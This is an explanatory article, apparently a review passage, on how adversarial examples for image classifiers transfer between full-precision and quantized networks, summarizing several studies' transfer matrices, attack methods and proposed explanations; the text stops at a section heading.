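# Adversarial attacks across numerical precisions and the robustness of networks with switchable bit widths

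## What are bit widths, adversarial examples and transfer attacks?

A neural network computes with weights, which are fixed after training, and activations, the intermediate values that each layer produces for a given input. The network's bit width, or precision, is the number of bits a device uses to store and compute each of these numbers. A full-precision model uses 32-bit floating point. A quantized model rounds its weights, its activations or both to a small set of values, with 256 values at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong.

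The same network often exists at several precisions. A developer trains and perhaps publishes a 32-bit version, while a phone or camera runs an 8-bit or 4-bit copy. An attacker who has one version can compute an adversarial example on it and try it on another. Cross-precision transfer occurs when the example fools the second version.

### Why devices round, and how

The most obvious reason to use fewer bits is to save memory. Storage grows in proportion to bit width, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 28 GB at 32 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, according to Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Large Models for Small Devices*. Integer arithmetic also runs faster and uses less energy on the chips common in embedded hardware. In tests on two Nvidia data-centre processors in *DEEP-GAP* (2026), 8-bit models had the lowest latency and used a half to a third as much memory as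 32-bit ones.

Networks lose almost no accuracy at 8 bits. In *Why Sub-4-Bit Vision CNNs Collapse*, Schroeder (2026) converted EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, from 32 to 8 bits. The file shrank from 20.43 to 6.00 MB, the median time per image on an ordinary processor fell from 9.81 to 6.65 milliseconds, and accuracy dropped by 0.06 percentage points. Going below 8 bits can make the network slower. The 4-bit version was only 3.59 MB but needed 15.43 milliseconds per image, because the processor lacked 4-bit instructions for some layers and had to unpack the numbers first.

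Much of the work on attacks uses a quantizer from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*. For a number x between 0 and 1 and a bit width k, it is

q(x) = round((2^k − 1)·x) / (2^k − 1)

The formula stretches x onto a scale from 0 to 2^k − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and shrinks the result back. Take x = 0.40:

| Bits k | Levels | (2^k − 1) · 0.40 | Nearest whole number | q(0.40) | Gap between levels |
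|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.400 | 0.067 |

The rounding error can be as large as half the gap between levels. At 4 bits the error is zero in this example because 0.40 happens to be one of the levels. The number is rounded down at 2 bits and up at 3 bits, so two quantized copies of a network can shift the same value in opposite directions.

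The formula applies directly to activations if the previous layer keeps them between 0 and 1. Weights can be negative, so Zhou and colleagues map them into that range with a tanh function, apply q, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1. Other quantizers let the designer choose the gap between levels and the position of zero. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this general form in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*.

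Post-training quantization rounds a finished full-precision model. Quantization-aware training rounds the numbers in every forward pass during training, so that the weights adapt to the rounding, while the training program keeps and updates a full-precision copy of the weights. At low bit widths, the choice of method has a large effect on accuracy. When Schroeder rounded the weights of the finished EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) fell from 72.86% to 23.03% at 4 bits and to 0.30% at 3 bits. Further training with 3-bit rounding raised the 3-bit accuracy to between 55% and 65%, depending on the run. The distinction also matters to an attacker, because a copy rounded after training shares its underlying weights with the original, whereas a network trained separately at 3 bits may have quite different ones.

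It also matters which numbers the designer rounds. Rounding only the weights saves memory, but the device can do its arithmetic in small integers only if the activations are rounded too. The usual shorthand for 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations is W4A4. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained networks of both kinds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 89% of test images correctly at full precision, 88% with 1-bit weights alone, and 79% with 1-bit weights and activations.

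### Why rounding has no useful gradient

Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Rounding has no useful slope. At 2 bits, every x between 1/6 and 1/2 becomes 0.333, so moving x from 0.40 to 0.41 doesn't change the rounded value, and the slope there is zero. At 1/6 and 1/2, the rounded value jumps and no slope exists. Because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive operations, a zero slope at the rounding step makes the gradient zero for everything before it.

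The straight-through estimator is the standard way round this. In the forward pass the program rounds as usual. In the backward pass it treats the rounding as if it were the identity function, with slope 1:

∂L/∂x ≈ ∂L/∂q(x) if x lies within the quantizer's range, and 0 outside it

A slope of 1 is right on average, because the staircase q(x) climbs from 0 to 1 as x does, but it is wrong at every point. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and called it "clearly a biased estimator". The estimate has the right sign for one layer of hard-threshold units, but not necessarily through several layers. According to *StableQAT* (2026), the mismatch with the true slope does the most harm at very low bit widths, which is consistent with the staircase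 having fewer and taller steps there.

Attackers run into the same obstacle, because most attacks follow the slope of the loss with respect to the input. If only the weights are rounded, attackers can still compute this slope, because the weights stay constant as the input varies and the network is as smooth a function of the input as before. Rounding the activations puts the staircase between the input and the output. The attacker can then use the straight-through estimator too, but it gives only an approximate direction. When the approximation is poor, the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

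### How attackers compute adversarial examples

Let x be an image with the correct label y. An adversarial example is a second image x′ that the model labels as something other than y and that lies within a distance ε of x, where ε is called the perturbation budget. Researchers usually measure this distance with ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets each value change by about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file, which is hard to see.

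Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the workhorse attack. Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, write it as a random start followed by a repeated step:

x₀ = x + noise drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

θ stands for the weights and α for the step size. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The Clip operation then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to ε. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so an estimate with the wrong size but the right sign doesn't affect the attack. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is the same procedure without the random start, and the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a single step of size ε.

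Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss as far as it allows, their attack looks for the smallest change that works. In its ℓ2 form the attacker picks the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · F(x + δ), where F(x′) = max(Z_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of Z_i(x′), −κ)

Z_i is the model's raw score for class i. While the correct class leads, F is positive, and minimising it moves δ in a direction that reduces the lead. With κ = 0, F stops falling once another class has caught up, and the attack then only has to reduce the size of δ. A search over the constant c balances the two terms. A larger κ requires the wrong class to lead by a larger margin, which takes a larger change but makes the example more likely to work on a different model.

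On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network of Bernhard and colleagues, BIM with ε = 0.03 left 7% of the images correctly classified, at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.17. The Carlini-Wagner attack left 3%, at about half that distance (0.58). It did so partly by changing a few pixels by a larger amount. Its largest change per image averaged 0.04, above BIM's limit of 0.03. Scores from the two attacks are therefore not directly comparable unless both attacks have the same budget.

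### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The main defence is to train on the attacks. Adversarial training, as Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) state it in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, solves a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change within the budget for the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program runs a few steps of PGD, often seven, on each batch of images and then updates the weights once. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, but it makes the network substantially more resistant to attack. A full-precision network that Fu and colleagues trained this way on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 82% of clean images and 51% of images under PGD-20.

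The 51% is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that a better one would find, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy and can be far above it. For example, Sen and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on one-step FGSM examples. It kept 76.56% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.39% under PGD with the same ε.

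Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights and rounding, and computes the gradient on it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a source model and submits it unchanged to a different target model. Bernhard and colleagues consider this a realistic threat for embedded devices because many products run well-known architectures. An attacker may know the full-precision model but not how the manufacturer rounded it.

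### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows robust accuracy for every combination of source and target. Each row is an attack precision, the bit width at which the attacker crafted the examples, and each column is an inference precision, the bit width at which the target runs. A low number means a successful attack. The figures below come from Bernhard and colleagues, who attacked five separately trained CIFAR-10 networks with BIM at ε = 0.03. The quantized networks have rounded weights and activations.

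| Crafted at | Run at 32 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 7% | 64% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
| 1 bit | 88% | 66% | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| 2 bits | 30% | 68% | 6% | 39% | 20% |
| 3 bits | 38% | 67% | 35% | 11% | 33% |
| 4 bits | 32% | 69% | 26% | 42% | 6% |
| No attack | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |

The diagonal, where the two precisions agree, holds the white-box results, and the other cells in the attack rows hold transfer results. Each column compares different attackers against the same target. The 4-bit network's accuracy drops from 88% to 6% under its own white-box attack and to 26% under examples from the full-precision network. The transferred attack therefore did about three quarters as much damage as the white-box attack (62 points against 82), although it left accuracy about four times as high. Both comparisons are accurate, and papers that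 describe transfer as "poor" usually mean the second.

The matrix does not have to be symmetric. Examples crafted at 3 bits leave the 4-bit network with 33% accuracy, while examples crafted at 4 bits leave the 3-bit network with 42%. Gaps of two or three percentage points mean little because each cell is based on 1,000 images.

A high transfer cell is good evidence of failed transfer only if the attack succeeded on its source network. The transfer cells in the 1-bit row are almost as high as the clean accuracies, but they don't show that attacks from 1-bit networks fail to transfer, because BIM hardly worked on the 1-bit network itself and left it at 66% accuracy (the diagonal cell). A different attack with the same ε, which estimates slopes by making trial changes to the image instead of using the network's gradients, reduced that network's accuracy to 16%.

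These five networks differ in training as well as precision, so the off-diagonal cells of the matrix reflect both effects. Fu and colleagues build their matrices from a single adversarially trained network rounded to each precision, which comes closer to isolating the effect of bit width.

A defender whose hardware can switch precision could exploit the gap between the diagonal and the rest of the table. In a scheme called random precision inference, the device would draw its precision at random for each image, here from 2, 3, 4 and 32 bits. If an attacker crafts examples at one precision, the defender's expected accuracy is the average of that row. The attacker's best row in this table is the 2-bit one, which leaves the defender with an average accuracy of 24%, compared with 6% to 11% when the defender uses any one of the four precisions for every image. The 24% figure assumes that the attacker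 crafts at only one precision. It is unclear how much of the gain remains when the attacker knows the whole set of precisions and searches for one change that works at all of them.

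## How often does an attack made at one precision succeed at another?

Published results range from almost complete transfer to almost none, even between two versions of the same network. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, crafted adversarial examples on a 32-bit CIFAR-10 classifier and ran them on a copy rounded to 8 bits. One attack left the original with 7% accuracy and the copy with 10%. Another also left the original with 7%, but the copy classified 78% of the images correctly. Much of the variation across the literature depends on whether the source and target networks share weights, and whether the attack stops at the smallest change that fools the source.

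### Shared weights or separate training

Costa and Pinto rounded the weights of trained networks, so their 32-bit source and 8-bit target had the same underlying weights. Fu and colleagues did the same with an adversarially trained network. Three other groups trained a new network for each bit width: Bernhard and colleagues; Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*; and Shrestha and Großmann (2024), in *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), the follow-up to this last paper, specifies that the quantized networks started from scratch, not from the full-precision weights.

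| Study | Networks and data | Bit widths besides 32 | What the group rounded | Weights of source and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernhard and colleagues | 9-layer convolutional network; CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Weights, or weights and activations | Separate |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | ResNet-18, VGG-11; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 1 to 16 | Input images, weights or activations | Separate |
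| Fu and colleagues | PreActResNet-18; CIFAR-10 | Several | Weights and activations | Shared |
| Shrestha and Großmann | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10; 8-layer network on MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 | Weights and activations | Separate |
| Costa and Pinto | ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10; two DS-CNN networks on other photographs | 8, 16 | Weights, activations and input images | Shared |

Separate training lowers transfer even when the precision stays the same. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten full-precision copies of each architecture, which differed only in their random starting weights. They then measured the share of adversarial examples fooling one copy that also fooled another, using only images that both copies had classified correctly. For networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the share under 40-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 was 90% for ResNet-18, 83% for VGG-11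 with batch normalization and 59% for plain VGG-11. With Adam, another common training algorithm, the shares were 98%, 49% and 52%. Between 2% and 51% of successful attacks therefore failed on a second network of the same precision, depending on the architecture and the training algorithm.

The type of attack made an even larger difference. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, which requires no margin, transferred between ResNet-18 copies 4% of the time. Raising κ to 30 increased that to 83%, but it also increased the average ℓ2 distance from 0.18 to 0.99. DeepFool, which pushes an image just past the nearest decision boundary, transferred 6% of the time. So if an attack with little or no margin fails to transfer from a 32-bit network to a separately trained 4-bit one, that isn't evidence that the bit width was responsible.

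All five groups measured transfer on convolutional networks, most of them small. Shrestha and Großmann's ResNet-20 has 269,000 parameters, and Costa and Pinto chose networks that fit on a microcontroller. None of the groups tested a vision transformer, so the percentages may not apply to one. The 2019 and 2020 results also used attacks that are now dated. Of the five groups, only Costa and Pinto measured transfer across precisions with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that appeared in 2020 and has since become a standard test.

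### From full precision to fewer bits

Costa and Pinto tested this direction most directly, because their source and target differ in nothing but rounding. These are their results for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, with every example crafted on the 32-bit network:

| Attack | Average ℓ2 distance | Run at 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ form | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
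| Square Attack, ℓ∞ form | 0.65 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| JSMA | 0.73 | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.19 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 form | 0.08 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| No attack | – | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |

The attacks in the lower half of the table look for the smallest change that flips the label, or stop at the first success. The Boundary Attack starts from a wrongly classified image and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. JSMA changes the most influential pixels one by one until the label flips, and the Square Attack adds random square patches until it does. An image that has only just crossed the source network's decision boundary can easily be on the correct side of the target network's. Rounding a network to 16 bits hardly alters it, yet almost half of DeepFool's successful examples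 no longer fooled the rounded network. The ℓ∞ form of the Carlini-Wagner attack is also designed to find a small change, but its examples were three times as far from the original as those of the ℓ2 form, and nearly all of them transferred.

At 8 bits, Costa and Pinto rounded the images as well as the network. DeepFool changed the pixel values by about 0.001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 0.004 apart, so rounding removes most changes of that size. An attacker who saved the images in an ordinary 8-bit file would lose most of these changes too, whatever the precision of the network. The 78% is therefore only partly a result about quantized networks. AutoAttack's changes averaged 0.003, large enough for many of them to remain after rounding.

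Costa and Pinto also ran PGD at a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of diseased coffee plants, the accuracies of the 32-bit and 16-bit networks fell together over the whole range. The 8-bit accuracy fell in steps, with no loss until the perturbation passed a threshold. Their third network, which detects whether a photograph contains a person, was more vulnerable to transferred PGD examples than the other two, but it resisted several other attacks. DeepFool examples left it with 70% accuracy at 8 bits, compared with 41% for the coffee-plant network. Costa and Pinto conclude that transfer depends heavily on the combination of attack and model. They also write that full-precision examples transfer poorly to quantized networks in general, but AutoAttack reduced every quantized network in the study to 10% accuracy or less.

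Even attacks that use their whole perturbation budget are less effective when transferred between separately trained networks. In the CIFAR-10 matrix of Bernhard and colleagues, BIM examples made on the full-precision network left the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks with 26% to 38% accuracy, compared with 6% to 11% under white-box attacks made on those networks themselves. Bit width does not seem to explain the gap. In networks with rounded weights and full-precision activations, the same BIM examples left accuracies of 28% at 1 bit, 33% at 2 bits, 29% at 3 bits and 27% at 4 bits. If coarser rounding made the attack less effective, accuracy should have been much higher at 1 bit than at 4 bits.

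Separate training is the likelier cause. The network of Bernhard and colleagues is a plain stack of convolutional layers with batch normalization, much like the VGG-11 variant above, and they trained it with Adam. For that combination, Ravikumar and colleagues found that only 49% of PGD examples transferred between two full-precision copies. Bernhard and colleagues' BIM examples transferred more often across precisions, causing the network with 4-bit weights and activations to misclassify about 70% of the images it normally gets right. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained different networks and counted transfer differently. Testing transfer between two full-precision networks with different seeds would have shown whether separate training was the cause, but Bernhard and colleagues did not include such a test.

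The network with both weights and activations at 1 bit is an exception. Its accuracy fell only from 79% to 64% under the transferred BIM examples, while the network with only its weights at 1 bit fell from 88% to 28%. The resistance therefore appears only when the activations are also at 1 bit.

The choice of attack also mattered more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. For transfer, Bernhard and colleagues tried values of κ from 5 to 25 in the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported the best result. On SVHN, these examples left the 2- to 4-bit networks with 23% to 27% accuracy, compared with 53% to 55% for BIM, so a test with BIM alone would have made the networks look far safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner examples were slightly less effective than BIM, leaving 32% to 41% accuracy.

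Shrestha and Großmann found poor transfer in all their tests. Each test used 1,000 images that both the source and target networks had classified correctly, and they averaged the results of three runs. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the source network every time and the Boundary Attack almost every time, yet both transferred badly. These two attacks also transfer worst between networks of equal precision. Shrestha and Großmann used κ = 5 for the Carlini-Wagner attack because higher values made most of the images unrecognisable. Ravikumar and colleagues reached κ = 30 with moderate changes to the images, as described above. Their attack ran for 100 optimisation steps per image, compared with 25 in Shrestha and Großmann's tests, which may explain the difference.

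The clean accuracies in this study also suggest that its networks differ by more than rounding. The full-precision ResNet-20 reached 89.1%, the 16-bit version 84.2% and the 2-bit version 86.5%. With 65,536 levels available, rounding can hardly have caused the 16-bit network's five-point drop, and it can't explain why that network did worse than the 2-bit one. The quantized networks also limit their activations to values between 0 and 1, which changes what they learn at any bit width. Ravikumar and colleagues saw a smaller drop of the same kind, from 93.3% at full precision to 91.2% with 16-bit activations. When attacks fail to transfer from 32 to 16 bits in networks like these, the number of bits probably has little to do with it.

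### From fewer bits to full precision

An attacker can also extract the compressed model from a device and use it against the full-precision version on a company's server, as Shrestha and Großmann point out. Fewer measurements exist for this direction. Costa and Pinto did not test it, because the software that rounded their networks leaves no usable gradients in the 8- and 16-bit versions. The fullest numbers come from Bernhard and colleagues, again with separately trained networks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both directions between the full-precision network and each network with quantized weights and activations:

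| Quantized network | FGSM: 32 bits to quantized | FGSM: quantized to 32 bits | Carlini-Wagner: 32 bits to quantized | Carlini-Wagner: quantized to 32 bits | SPSA: 32 bits to quantized | SPSA: quantized to 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 58% | 82% | 64% | 77% | 64% | 81% |
| 2 bits | 41% | 45% | 38% | 29% | 28% | 57% |
| 3 bits | 40% | 49% | 41% | 25% | 38% | 42% |
| 4 bits | 40% | 46% | 32% | 36% | 23% | 33% |

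SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which works by making trial changes to the image, succeeded on the 1-bit network, unlike BIM. The full-precision network still classified 81% of the images it produced there correctly, only eight points below its clean accuracy, and the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks classified 76% to 79% correctly. Attacks that succeed on the fully binary network therefore transfer badly, and larger changes did not help much. The Carlini-Wagner examples made on the 1-bit network that also fooled the full-precision network had an average ℓ2 distance of 1.95, more than twice that of the examples that transferred from the full-precision network to the 1-bit one. Even so, the full-precision network classified 77% of the Carlini-Wagner images made on the 1-bit network correctly.

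Attacks from 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks did far more damage. They cut the full-precision network's accuracy from 89% on clean inputs to between 25% and 57%, depending on the attack and the source network. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 96% to between 28% and 58%. An attacker who has only a 3- or 4-bit copy of the product can therefore still severely reduce the original's accuracy, even if the manufacturer trained the two separately.

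Shrestha and Großmann found the opposite for the 1-bit network, at least for one attack. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the target networks, it transferred best when they computed it on the 1-bit network and worst when they computed it on the full-precision one. Part of the difference from Bernhard and colleagues' results may come from the attack budget, since the universal pattern could change pixel values by up to 0.1, more than three times the limit of 0.03 for BIM, FGSM and SPSA. The two groups also used different methods to binarize their networks.

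### Between two quantized widths

Adversarial examples transfer between two quantized networks about as well as they transfer to and from a full-precision one. The networks of Bernhard and colleagues with rounded weights and full-precision activations are the easiest to compare, because all of them have a clean accuracy of 88%. BIM examples crafted on the 2-, 3- or 4-bit network reduced the accuracy of the other two to between 20% and 28%, and that of the network they were crafted on to between 6% and 8%. Such examples therefore transfer about as well between networks whose weights differ by one or two bits as between a 4-bit network and a full-precision one.

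When Bernhard and colleagues rounded the activations too, the choice of attack again made a large difference. Carlini-Wagner examples made on the 2-bit network reduced the 4-bit network's accuracy to 15%, while SPSA examples made on the same network reduced it to 39%. When the examples were made on the 4-bit network and tested on the 3-bit network, accuracy was 36% with Carlini-Wagner and 44% with SPSA. The Carlini-Wagner examples had a smaller ℓ2 distance than the SPSA ones (about 0.9 compared with 1.35), but they could change individual pixels by more than 0.03, so neither attack had a strictly smaller budget.

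Shrestha and Großmann also sent examples from the different versions of ResNet-20 to other architectures: versions of ResNet-44, which has more than twice as many parameters, and an 11-layer network of a different design with 4.5 million parameters. The examples transferred no worse than they did among the ResNet-20 versions. Sources that did well within the ResNet-20 family usually did well against the other networks too, so an attacker could rank sources without access to the target. The result also fits the view that separate training accounts for much of the loss in transfer, because sharing an architecture, as a 2-bit and an 8-bit ResNet-20 do, seems to help the attacker little.

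Attacks can also transfer poorly between precisions that were not trained separately, as Fu and colleagues found with their single adversarially trained network. Adversarial examples made at one precision were consistently less effective at another, whether the two precisions were close together or far apart. This held for both attacks they tested, PGD-20 and an ℓ∞ form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and for two kinds of adversarial training, one with seven-step PGD and one with a single-step attack that needs less compute.

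The word "poor" needs care here, because adversarial training narrows the accuracy gap between attacks that transfer and attacks that don't. White-box PGD-20 lowered the accuracy of this network's full-precision version by only about 31 percentage points, so accuracy under an attack that failed to transfer at all could be at most that much higher than under the white-box attack. In the matrix of Bernhard and colleagues, where white-box attacks left most networks below 12% accuracy, the difference could exceed 75 points.

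Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with that of Costa and Pinto, who also used shared weights and found that AutoAttack lost less than three percentage points of its effect between 32 and 8 bits on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training may explain part of the difference. When Costa and Pinto repeated their tests on adversarially trained networks, the largest loss for AutoAttack and the ℓ∞ form of the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 5.6 to 17.2 percentage points, with the 17.2-point loss occurring on the person detector. The attacks also differed, because Fu and colleagues used the gradients of the rounded network, which are specific to one precision, whereas Costa and Pinto always used those of the 32-bit network. Neither paper varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

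### When one direction is easier than the other

Ravikumar and colleagues report the clearest asymmetry, in which attacks transferred far more easily from a 2-bit ResNet-18 to other models than from other models to the 2-bit one. Only the input images were 2-bit. The network's first step reduced each colour channel to four levels, while the weights and activations stayed at full precision. With levels that coarse, a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255 often disappears before it reaches the first layer, which makes the network hard to attack. The group also saw a weaker asymmetry with 4-bit inputs and with halftoned inputs, which are images converted to patterns of dots.

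The protection lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 88% with 2-bit inputs and to 78% with 1-bit inputs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 56% to 50% and 40%, respectively. For rounded weights and activations, Ravikumar and colleagues found no general pattern, as results varied with the dataset and architecture. They declined to recommend any bit width to attackers or defenders.

In the tables of Bernhard and colleagues, the result for quantized inputs does not hold consistently for other kinds of rounding. Their CIFAR-10 network with 1-bit weights and full-precision activations behaved like the network with 2-bit inputs. BIM examples made on it left the full-precision network and the others with only quantized weights at 20% to 28% accuracy, while examples made on those networks left it at 28% to 39%. When weights and activations were both at 2 bits, the asymmetry under SPSA was reversed.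 Examples from the full-precision network left the 2-bit network at 28% accuracy, but examples from the 2-bit network left the full-precision one at 57%. Under BIM the two directions were almost equal, at 32% and 30%.

Transfer can also be asymmetric between networks of the same precision. Ravikumar and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 30 between full-precision ResNet-18 networks that differed in their training algorithm. Examples made on networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fooled Adam-trained ones 88% of the time, but only 15% transferred in the opposite direction. The attack does not fix a perturbation budget, and it reached the required margin with much smaller changes on the Adam-trained networks (an average ℓ2 distance of 0.27) than on the SGD-trained ones (0.99). Under PGD, with the same budget in both directions, the rates were 92% and 95%.

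The same thing may have happened in Bernhard and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner results, where the 3-bit network looks like a better source of attacks than target. Examples made on it left the full-precision network with 25% accuracy, while examples made on the full-precision network left the 3-bit network with 41%. But the 3-bit network's examples also had a larger average ℓ2 distance (0.98 compared with 0.82). With BIM, where the perturbation budget was the same for both networks, accuracy was 38% in both directions.

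## Why does changing the precision break some attacks and not others?

Bernhard and colleagues offered two explanations for the poor transfer they measured, and most later papers have adopted both. The first is quantization shift: rounding maps a clean value and its attacked counterpart to the same level, which removes the attacker's change. The second is gradient misalignment: the loss rises in different directions at different precisions, so a perturbation that follows one network's gradient has little effect on the other network. Fu and colleagues later suggested that the rounding noise between two precisions protects against the perturbation, because an attacker who computes gradients at one precision can't learn the noise at the other.

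### What rounding does to a small change

Quantization shift is easiest to see in a single activation. The 2-bit quantizer rounds both 0.40 and 0.48 to 0.333, so a change of 0.08 disappears. But it rounds 0.48 to 0.333 and 0.52 to 0.667, so a change of 0.04 grows to 0.333. Costa and Pinto conclude that rounding removes small perturbations and amplifies larger ones, but for activations the two effects tend to cancel. If a value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels, a change of 0.04 has a 12% chance of crossing a rounding threshold, and 12% of 0.333 is 0.04. Rounding therefore makes individual changes erratic but leaves the average change the same. A layer with thousands of activations averages out some of that noise.

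Input images differ in that their pixels already sit on the 8-bit levels, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. This probably explains why the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit networks fell in steps as the PGD budget grew. Their results with adversarial training also fit this explanation. The training increased the average size of DeepFool's changes, on the person detector from an ℓ2 distance of 0.22 to as much as 2.88. The 8-bit networks with this defence were less accurate under transferred DeepFool examples than those with other training-based defences, apparently because the larger changes moved pixels to the next level.

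Shrestha and Großmann also apply quantization shift to attacks transferred from a quantized network to a full-precision one. Weights that are equal in the quantized network may differ in the full-precision one, so a change computed on the quantized network can activate unintended units in the full-precision one. They similarly explain the poor transfer of JSMA by noting that the most influential pixels may differ between precisions.

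*Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how far an attack moved the output of each layer in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, relative to the size of the clean output. Adversarial examples made on the full-precision version moved the outputs of the 2- to 5-bit versions much less than white-box examples did. But an attack that transfers imperfectly between two full-precision networks should show the same pattern, so this measurement doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

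### How far an attack has to overshoot

Shift, misalignment and noise all affect the same quantity, the difference between the two networks' scores at the altered image. Let s(x) be the full-precision network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network is right when s(x) is positive. At precision q the score is

s_q(x) = s(x) + e_q(x)

where e_q is the error that rounding introduces. Suppose an attacker working at precision p finds an image x′ with s_p(x′) = −m, so that m is the distance by which the attack overshoots the decision boundary, measured in score. The score of the same image at precision q is then

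s_q(x′) = −m + e_q(x′) − e_p(x′)

The attack carries over when m > e_q(x′) − e_p(x′). An overshoot larger than the gap between the two errors is always enough. A smaller one works only if e_q(x′) is less than e_p(x′). The same condition applies to separately trained networks, but e_q then includes the differences in what the two networks learned, which can be much larger than the effect of rounding.

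A model with two inputs shows the condition at work. Its full-precision weights are (0.40, −0.55), and its class is the sign of the score. Rounding the size of each weight with the 2-bit quantizer and keeping the sign gives (1/3, −2/3). For the input (1.0, 0.4) the scores are 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18 at full precision and 0.333 − 0.267 = 0.067 at 2 bits. The attacker lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by the same amount:

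| Change per coordinate | Altered input | Full-precision score | 2-bit score | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.40) | 0.180 | 0.067 | Neither |
| 0.07 | (0.93, 0.47) | 0.114 | −0.003 | 2-bit only |
| 0.20 | (0.80, 0.60) | −0.010 | −0.133 | Both |

With a change of 0.07, the attack overshoots the 2-bit boundary by 0.003. This is less than the 0.117 difference between the two scores, so the full-precision model still classifies the input correctly. With a change of 0.20, the overshoot is 0.133, which exceeds the difference of 0.123, so the attack carries over to the full-precision model.

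Gradient misalignment plays almost no part here. The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, and the two models' weight vectors have the same signs, so an attacker would change the input in the same way for either model. Of the 0.123 gap in the last row, 0.113 was already there on the clean input.

Rounding has moved the boundary closer to some inputs and further from others, so the 2-bit model isn't weaker in general. For example, both models put the input (0.5, 0.5) in the negative class, with scores of −0.075 at full precision and −0.167 at 2 bits, but a change of 0.08 per coordinate flips only the full-precision model's prediction.

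*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a geometric counterpart of this condition for full-precision models. Two models' decision boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the data. For example, a logistic regression model's boundary was about 4 units from the data in one measured direction, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. An attacker who moves an input well past one boundary has therefore usually moved it past the others too.

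### Why the smallest changes transfer worst

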